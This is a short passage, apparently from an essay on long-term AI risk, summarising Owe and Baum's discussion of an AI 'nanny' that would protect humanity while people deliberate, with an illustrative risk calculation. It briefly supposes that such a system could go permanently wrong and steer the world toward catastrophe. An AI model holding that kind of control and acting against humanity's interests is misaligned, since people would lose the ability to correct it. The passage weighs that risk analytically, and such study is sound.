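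People might not get centuries to decide. Developers may race to build advanced AI, and Owe and Baum point out that delay would also postpone AI's help against other threats. One proposal they mention is a moderately powerful AI "nanny" that would protect humanity while people reflected. They warn that a badly designed one could steer the world towards catastrophe. In the example above, a nanny might cut the risk from 20% to 2% per century but could also go permanently wrong at the start. It would still improve the chance of a good outcome if the chance of its going wrong was less than about 53%. If the risk were already 2% without the nanny, any chance of its going wrong would make a good outcome less likely.
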